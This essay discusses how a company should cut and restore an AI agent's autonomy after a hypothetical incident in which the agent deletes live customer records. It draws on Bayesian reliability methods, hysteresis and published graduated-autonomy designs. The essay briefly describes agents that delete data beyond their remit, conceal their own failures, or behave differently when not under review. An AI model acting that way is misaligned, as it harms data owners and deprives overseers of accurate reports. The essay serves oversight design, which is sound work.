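The conclusion that the agent is probably sound depends heavily on the assumption that it fails either once in 100,000 tasks or once in 1,000. Suppose the company also thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 5,000, and lowers the initial chance that it is sound from 90% to 80%. A run of 5,000 clean tasks is only weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. After the deletion, there is a 49% chance that the agent is sound and a 47% chance that it fails once in 5,000 tasks.

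The company must also account for its engineers, who reviewed every plan while the agent built its record. If they caught 80% of the dangerous plans, a flawed agent would have done visible damage only about once in 5,000 tasks. The clean record would then lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4%, and the deletion, which no engineer had reviewed, would raise it to about 80%.

This second problem is easy to reduce. If the engineers had recorded each plan they rejected as dangerous, the company could count those plans as failures, and the record would measure the agent alone. Without such a log, the company should give much less credit for reviewed tasks than for tasks the agent completed unchecked.

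Nobody knows the exact failure rates, so a company shouldn't base an agent's autonomy on a single percentage from this calculation. The calculation is more reliable for comparing failures. A failure should count for more when it comes early, when a sound agent would hardly ever cause it, and when the earlier record was a poor test.

### Reasoning from the worst case

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, for people who don't trust their own starting assumptions. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. The method then considers every set of starting beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the worst answer.

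In the basic case, the worst set of beliefs contains just two possible failure rates, as in the calculation for the agent. In the example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor can at first claim only that the system will fail on about 1 demand in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim improves to about 1 in 1,750. It can never get better than 1 in 2,000, because the assessor never expressed any belief in a lower rate.

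Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply the method to the question behind Littlewood and Wright's second rule. Given any number of past successes and failures, they calculate the lowest chance, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, of getting through the next m demands. An assessor can therefore use this kind of forecast without treating every failure rate as equally likely.

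The most useful result for revocation concerns the kind of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In the paper, an assessor reaches 95% confidence in the monitor after a long clean run, and then it fails once. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more clean decisions the assessor needs to regain that confidence.

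The answer depends on whether the log records the type of failure. In one case, a failure follows about 900 billion clean decisions, and an assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred would ask for about a thousandth as many and wrongly think this was cautious. Both assessors have grounds to believe that even a good monitor occasionally makes each kind of error. Without such grounds, an assessor who knows the type can never regain 95% confidence.

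That extreme result has the same logic as the concealment example. If a sound system would never fail in a certain way, one such failure proves the system isn't sound, and no number of later successes can change that. Companies shouldn't apply the worst case literally, or they would permanently ban many agents for one ordinary mistake. But they should record what kind of failure occurred, and look for evidence that sound agents sometimes fail that way before treating the failure as bad luck.

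### When successes depend on one another

All the calculations so far treat tasks as independent, but an agent's tasks often aren't. It may do hundreds of similar clean-ups in folders that nobody uses, and once one succeeds, the next is almost certain to succeed too.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study assessors who think there is a small chance, such as 5%, that successes cluster together. Clean tests at first raise their confidence in the software, but in the worst case that confidence peaks and then declines towards zero as the clean run continues. A longer run makes it more plausible that all the tests were easy or that the testers were missing failures. If the tests are perfectly dependent, software that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands has about a 99.99% chance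 of passing every test, no matter how many there are.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) found that a few failures can help establish that a system is reliable. A mixture of successes and failures shows that the tests weren't all alike and that failures could be detected. A very long run of successes after those failures can then bring confidence close to certainty. In the paper's driverless-car example, each extra failure greatly increases the amount of failure-free driving needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. Some AI reviewers in Chen's password game may therefore have been right to react more strongly to two adjacent failures.

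A company can get most of the benefit of a real failure, without losing real data, by testing the agent on copies with tasks that a weak agent would fail. Passing 200 tests in which some of the files are still in use is better evidence that the agent avoids dangerous deletions than another 5,000 clean-ups of empty folders.

### When the system has changed

After an incident, a company often replaces or repairs the agent and believes the new version is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that crediting the new version with the old one's record can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse.

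In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After the new system has handled 10,000 demands without failing, an assessor who started from the old system's failure-rate estimates would expect it to fail about once in 12,100. If the new system is no worse than the old one, the worst case is about once in 7,200. The estimates differ because an improvement may remove the faults that a test would have caught and leave the ones it would miss. A repaired agent could likewise handle every clean-up the engineers try and still delete live data in a rarer situation.

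Doubt about the improvement matters much more at the start. Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the new system fails on its next demand is 11%. After 10 clean demands it is about 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Even a short trial of a replacement is valuable because it quickly rules out a disastrous one.

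The old record can still have some value as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either keeping all earlier evidence or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car has driven safely in a city through the winter and must now drive there in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving helps less and less.

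That is roughly one new task for every eight old ones, but a company shouldn't treat this as a general ratio. The car and its software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. A new language model may behave differently in ways nobody can list beforehand, so its predecessor's record probably deserves less credit than the winter driving did.

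### The case for a full reset

A reset is easy to understand and predict, and nobody has to argue about the odds that an agent is sound. This matters right after an incident, when the people who depend on the agent will suggest numbers that favour it. But Littlewood and Wright's rules are nearly as simple to use. Someone works out the required totals in advance, and after a failure the company subtracts the number of tasks the agent has already done from the relevant total. It can avoid most of the arguments about odds by agreeing beforehand on a few categories of failure, with a fixed deduction from the track record for each.

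Resets may also deter carelessness, because a supplier that could lose a record built over years has a strong reason to test its agent properly. But the threat is weak when an agent is new, since its supplier has almost no record to lose. A penalty in the contract could deter suppliers in both cases, without requiring the company to disregard what it has learned from watching an agent for years.

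A change in the system is a much better reason to reset the record than one serious failure. When the supplier replaces the model, most of the old record describes a model no longer in use. This is true whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a company that waits for a failure before discounting the record will have given the new model too much autonomy in the meantime.

A reset is most justified when the record never tested the ability that failed. Suppose none of the agent's 5,000 clean tasks involved a folder that was still in use. Those tasks provide almost no evidence about whether the agent checks before deleting. If a flawed agent is again 100 times as likely to make this mistake, the first deletion of live data raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 92%. Someone who counts the 5,000 irrelevant tasks would put it at 7%. The company should give no credit for those tasks when deciding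 about deletions, but it can still count them when deciding about library updates.

However, a full reset throws away information and gives people more reason to hide failures. In the example, a debit for an ordinary failure cancels about 4,650 clean tasks, however long the record is. A reset cancels the whole record, which may be 5,000 tasks for one agent and 50,000 for another, so the teams whose agents have gained the most autonomy have the most to lose from reporting a failure. If an engineer restores files the agent deleted and tells nobody, the record looks cleaner than it is, and the company may relax review further.

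### Debit, reset or bar

The company should choose between these responses according to why the failure happened and whether the old record was a fair test of it.

| What happened | What to do with the old record |
| --- | --- |
| The agent made an error that sound agents sometimes make, in work the record covers | Debit it, by more if the failure came early |
| The record never included this kind of work | Reset it for that work and keep it for the rest |
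| The supplier had changed the model | Reset it, or give partial credit where there is good evidence that the new model is no worse |
| The agent hid a failure | Discard everything that depended on the agent's own reports, and trust it less than a new agent |
| A person removed failures from the log | Discard the affected part, and rebuild it from independent sources where possible |

A permanent bar is a separate decision about what the agent may do, and a company can impose one without thinking badly of the agent. It makes sense when a repeat of the failure would do irreversible damage, ruling one out would take decades of evidence, and the agent can do its job without the permission. Replit's ban on changing live databases is a good example.

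Deliberate concealment also justifies a permanent bar, but one that applies to the version of the model that did it. The company should keep that version away from any work where only the agent's own reports would reveal a failure. The company usually loses little by this, since suppliers replace their models often. The bar shouldn't automatically extend to the successor, but if the supplier trained the successor in the same way, the company shouldn't ignore the earlier concealment either. It should test the successor for concealment before putting it to work.

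In the case of the deleted customer records, the company should first search the 5,000 tasks for clean-ups in which some of the data was still in use. If there were hundreds and the agent left that data alone each time without an engineer's help, a debit is enough. If there were none, or if engineers had stopped the dangerous plans, the company should reset the record for deletions. In either case, the agent can keep its credit for library updates unless the cause of the deletion could affect those too.

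## How should autonomy be given back?

A company should need stronger evidence to restore an agent's autonomy than to leave it in place. The best evidence is that engineers have found the cause of the incident and tested a repair on new cases. Until then, the agent should keep working under review where possible, because an unused agent produces no evidence that it has improved.

### Why one threshold is not enough

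Suppose engineers audit 50 of an agent's plans every week, and the agent works without review the following week only if at least 90% of them are free of mistakes. An agent whose true rate of mistake-free plans is exactly 90% will pass in about 62% of weeks, by chance. In a year of 50 working weeks, it will gain or lose autonomy about 24 times, although the agent never changes.

Each switch between autonomy and human review is disruptive. Engineers have to find time for reviewing, other teams have to adjust to slower or faster work, and after several reversals people may stop caring which rule applies.

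Hysteresis reduces the flipping by requiring stronger evidence to raise an autonomy level than to keep it. Every rule in this table withdraws autonomy after a week below 90%, but the rules differ in what the agent needs to regain it.

| Needed to regain autonomy | Switches a year for an agent that is right 90% of the time | Average wait for an agent that is now right 98% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
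| 90% in one week | 24 | 1.0 weeks |
| 95% in one week | 9 | 1.1 weeks |
| 95% in two weeks running | 1 | 2.3 weeks |

The strictest rule almost stops the flipping, and an agent that has really improved waits little more than a week longer. But the borderline agent spends about 97% of its time under review even though it meets the 90% standard. A company that finds this too harsh can audit more plans each week, which makes the results less noisy and allows a smaller gap.

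Firms that open and close plants face a similar problem. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) analysed a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. Suppose a mine costs $100 per tonne to run. Opening it costs $200 per tonne of yearly output, closing it costs $100 per tonne of yearly output, and the interest rate is 5%. By simple accounting, the owner should open the mine at a price above $110 and close it at a price below $95. Dixit found that the owner should wait for a higher price before opening and a lower one before closing. A price that has only just crossed either threshold may soon cross back, and the owner would then have paid to switch twice. The gap between the opening and closing prices is large even when the switching costs are small.

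A company should cut an agent's autonomy quickly and restore it slowly, unlike Dixit's firm, which is slow in both directions. A late cut can let through damage that nobody can undo, while a late restoration usually means some hours of review. Switching costs justify a gap between the two thresholds, but the company has to place it according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A five-point gap

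*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a design with such a gap. A score from 0 to 100 determines an agent's tier. It combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over the agent's last 50 actions.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | 0–40 | None: every agent starts here | Read and list only |
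| T2 | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while people review anomalies |
| T4 | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

To move up, an agent must keep its score five points above the new tier's floor for a full window of 50 actions. The threshold for moving down is the floor itself, so a score of 73 keeps an agent in T3 but isn't enough to promote one from T2. An agent also moves down immediately if the software detects an attacker's instructions in its input, or if its safety score drops below a separate minimum, regardless of its other scores.

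The design also keeps collecting evidence. It mixes a few test cases with known answers into the agent's normal work, and it lowers the safety score when people reject the agent's proposals. If they reject 30% of them, the score can't exceed 70.

The weakness of the AWS scheme is that failures stop counting too soon. Fifty actions after an incident, the failure no longer affects the score, and after about fifty more successful actions the agent can qualify for promotion. An action is a single tool call, so this could take an afternoon, as could the 79 normal outcomes that undo an anomaly in AGENTCAP. An agent that destroys data once in 5,000 actions would have a 98% chance of getting through 100 actions without doing so. AWS offers its numbers as a starting template, and a company protecting customer records would need much longer windows.

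None of the promotion rules requires anyone to know why the agent failed. When safety drops too low, the system reverts to the last version of the agent that passed its tests. Reverting helps if a recent change caused the failure, but the older version may have the same flaw.

### One violation down, a good average up

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that controls which information AI agents can see and act on. After a single violation, an AI verifier bars the agent from information as sensitive as what it mishandled. The agent regains access only when its estimated probability of behaving responsibly is high enough.

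The estimate starts from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then takes in the agent's last 100 operations. If all operations count equally, an agent with s clean operations and f violations has a trust score of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

Li and colleagues give 0.98 as an example threshold. An agent with no violations reaches a score of exactly 0.98 after 48 clean operations and exceeds it after 49. With one violation, it needs 97 clean operations to reach 0.98 and 98 to exceed it. One violation therefore roughly doubles the requirement, as one failure does under Littlewood and Wright's second rule for reactor software.

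However, this system can reverse its own demotions. Suppose an agent completes 99 clean operations and then commits a violation. It loses access, but its trust score is still 100/102 ≈ 0.9804, so the verifier could promote it again immediately. The intended caution is lost because a single violation triggers demotion, but promotion depends on an average over a long record.

Li and colleagues give more weight to operations that involve sensitive information, which can help. If the violation counts double, the score falls to 0.971, and the agent has to wait until the violation drops out of the 100-operation window. But they don't specify the weights, and low weights cause the opposite problem. If every operation has a weight of 0.48 or less, even 100 clean operations can't raise the score above 0.98. A simpler safeguard would be to require a minimum number of clean operations since autonomy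 was cut.

A threshold of 0.98 also allows about one violation in every 50 actions, which is far too many for deletions. Limiting violations to 1 in 5,000 would require a threshold of 0.9998, and an agent with one failure would need about 10,000 clean deletions to reach it. At 10 deletions a day, that would take about 1,000 days.

### The information trap

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Undeserved distrust tends to last longer than undeserved trust because people who think too badly of an option avoid it and never discover their mistake, while those who think too well of it use it and find out.

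The effect can occur even when someone doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a person who tries an option twice, where the option's results vary around a true average of zero. If the first two results average above zero, the person tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The final average is below zero 58.7% of the time, because the first two results are two-thirds of the evidence after a bad start but only a sixth after a good one.

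Better statistics don't solve this. Denrell shows that people who update their beliefs perfectly are right on average, but most still end up underestimating the option because they have seen too little of it after a bad start. Denrell and March find that reacting more slowly to bad results reduces the bias but makes people stay longer with options that really are bad. A company should instead cut autonomy quickly and keep collecting evidence.

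An experiment on trust between people suggests that this can work. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who always learned how the stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who found out only when they chose to trust.

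Full review at level 1 gives a company the same kind of feedback. Without having to trust the agent, the company learns whether each clean-up plan was safe. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for AI compliance, starts recovery this way, with a person confirming every consequential output before it takes effect. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) suggests using a share of the savings from automation to pay for checks that run alongside normal work. An agent may behave differently when it isn't under review, so the company should still restore autonomy in steps and watch how the agent behaves.

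### A date, a count or a repair

Some companies restore autonomy after a fixed period, as Amazon reportedly planned to do after 90 days. A fixed date is easy to plan around, and there is no dispute about whether it has arrived. But an agent that sits idle for 90 days comes back with the same flaw unless someone fixes it. The date works better as a deadline for deciding whether to restore autonomy.

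A count of clean tasks at least requires the agent to do something. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Demotion is immediate, and any team member can trigger it without approval.

The value of a task count depends on which tasks it includes. Suppose 1 in 50 of the hypothetical agent's deletion plans involves data that someone still uses. A month under review covers about 200 plans, but only about four of them test the ability that failed.

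Giving autonomy back also depends on the reviewers. *The Digital Apprentice* bases promotion partly on how often people correct an agent's work, and recommends planted test cases to catch reviewers who have stopped checking carefully. It also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule would block an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because its rate could not fall any further. A fixed limit on corrections would avoid the problem.

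A tested repair is the strongest reason to restore an agent's autonomy because it gives grounds to expect that the agent will behave differently next time. *ARC-2* requires an analysis of the root cause and confirmation of the repair before a system regains its authority. If engineers can't find the cause, the company can leave the agent under review for that kind of work, or change the system so that the same failure would do much less harm.

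A system's apology or explanation is weak evidence that it has been fixed, because a system that still has the fault can produce the same words. At most, an explanation gives engineers a possible cause to test.

### What a tested repair involves

Engineers first have to reproduce the failure. Suppose the engineers at the invented company run the original clean-up 50 times in a safe copy of the database, and the agent deletes live records in 15 of those runs. They discover that the agent decides whether data is in use by checking when it was last changed. The customer records had not changed for a year, but the billing system read them every month.

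Success after a repair means little unless the agent failed the same test before it. If the agent had deleted nothing in 50 runs before the repair, 50 clean runs afterwards would not show that the repair worked. But if it had failed 30% of the time before, 50 clean runs would be almost impossible if the failure rate had not changed.

The engineers then give the agent a tool that shows which programs have read the data, and instruct it to check before every deletion. The 50 reruns are now clean. But the repair may work only on that case, so the engineers also need new cases of the same kind, preferably written by someone who didn't design the repair. One might involve a backup that another team relies on, and another a file that a program reads once a quarter. Some cases should contain data that nobody needs, because an agent that has stopped deleting anything would pass all the others.

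Repairs can introduce new faults. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) therefore proposes limiting confidence in a repair according to how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously assume a 50% chance that the repaired software is no worse than the old version, because programmers are more likely to improve software than to harm it.

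In the earlier example of a replaced system, assuming 50% instead of 90% raises the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand from 11% to 51% before any tests. But that chance falls to 2.8% after 10 clean tests and to 0.13% after 1,000.

After a successful repair, the company should restore autonomy only for the kinds of work that the tests covered. The clean-up tests are little evidence of whether the agent can safely close customer accounts, so that work needs separate tests if the company restricted it too. Malik's separate levels for each category of incident also allow autonomy to be returned in part.

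### When a new model replaces the one that failed

The supplier may release a new model before the engineers have finished. Even if the new model scores better overall, it may have new failures, so a higher score doesn't show that the problem is solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small models across five updates. In one set of programming tasks, the old version had solved between 121 and 296 problems, depending on the update, and the new version failed between 17 and 40 of those.

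Larger models may lose fewer abilities when a supplier updates them. Still, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) finds a similar pattern in six families of models that judge search results. It also finds that going back to an older version can lose more correct answers than a successful upgrade did. A company that automatically returns to an earlier version after a failure may therefore remove one dangerous mistake and bring back many others.

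*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its underlying model changes, until it is revalidated. That is safe, but the agent would often be suspended if the supplier releases models frequently. The invented company could instead let the new model do easily reversible work while keeping its deletions at level 1. The new model would inherit the old one's restrictions but could lose them quickly by passing the tests the engineers have already built.

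If the new model passes without the repair, the company should still keep the new tool, because keeping it takes few resources and the next model might need it.

### Pressure to restore autonomy early

The cost of extra review puts managers under pressure to end it early. After the deletion, reviewing the original agent's 10 daily deletions costs the company about $170 a day. If 1 deletion in 12,000 would do $500,000 of damage, as estimated earlier, and engineers catch 80% of dangerous plans, this review prevents an expected loss of about $330 a day. Ending it early would save money in almost every month but lose money on average.

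Pressure to restore autonomy is sometimes justified. If engineers find the cause in two days and finish the tests in a week, another two months of review mostly wastes their time. *ARC-2* warns that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the problem. A company that wants its staff to report failures therefore has to offer a believable way for autonomy to be restored.

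Within days of the incident, before the cost of review has built up, the company can write down the conditions for restoring autonomy. This helps it resist bad reasons for haste. Someone whose targets don't depend on the agent should decide whether it has met the conditions. *Making Agents More Consistent* and *The Digital Apprentice* both require a person to authorise every increase in autonomy. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the company can restore part of the autonomy, as the US aviation regulator did when it let Boeing certify some of its aircraft in alternating weeks.

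### Giving back the clean-ups

Suppose the repaired agent handles 300 new test cases involving live data without a mistake. The company can then be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 such cases. If 1 in 50 real deletions involves live data, and the test cases were typical of these, at most about 1 in 5,000 of the agent's deletions would be harmful.

That isn't good enough to allow permanent deletions without review. At $500,000 per mistake, review was worth its cost whenever the risk exceeded 1 in 24,000. The agent would need to pass about 1,440 new cases to get below that level, and the engineers might run out of ideas for realistic cases long before then.

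The company can more easily reduce the cost of each mistake. It changes the database to keep deleted data for 30 days in a holding area that the agent has no permission to empty. If a wrong deletion now costs $5,000 to fix, reviewing deletions in advance saves money only when more than about 1 in 235 is harmful. The agent did comfortably better than that in tests.

The company therefore moves deletions from level 1 to level 2. The agent carries them out, and an engineer reads the log the next day and restores anything that should have stayed. After three months without a wrong deletion, deletions of ordinary files return to level 3, with random audits. One wrong deletion moves them back to level 1 until someone has found the cause. Every new model has to pass the fresh cases before it can delete anything without approval.

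Permanent erasure is different because a company may need some records only once a year, such as for its tax return, and nobody would notice within 30 days that they were gone. An engineer therefore approves the final erasure of customer records in one monthly batch, and the agent never gets that permission back.
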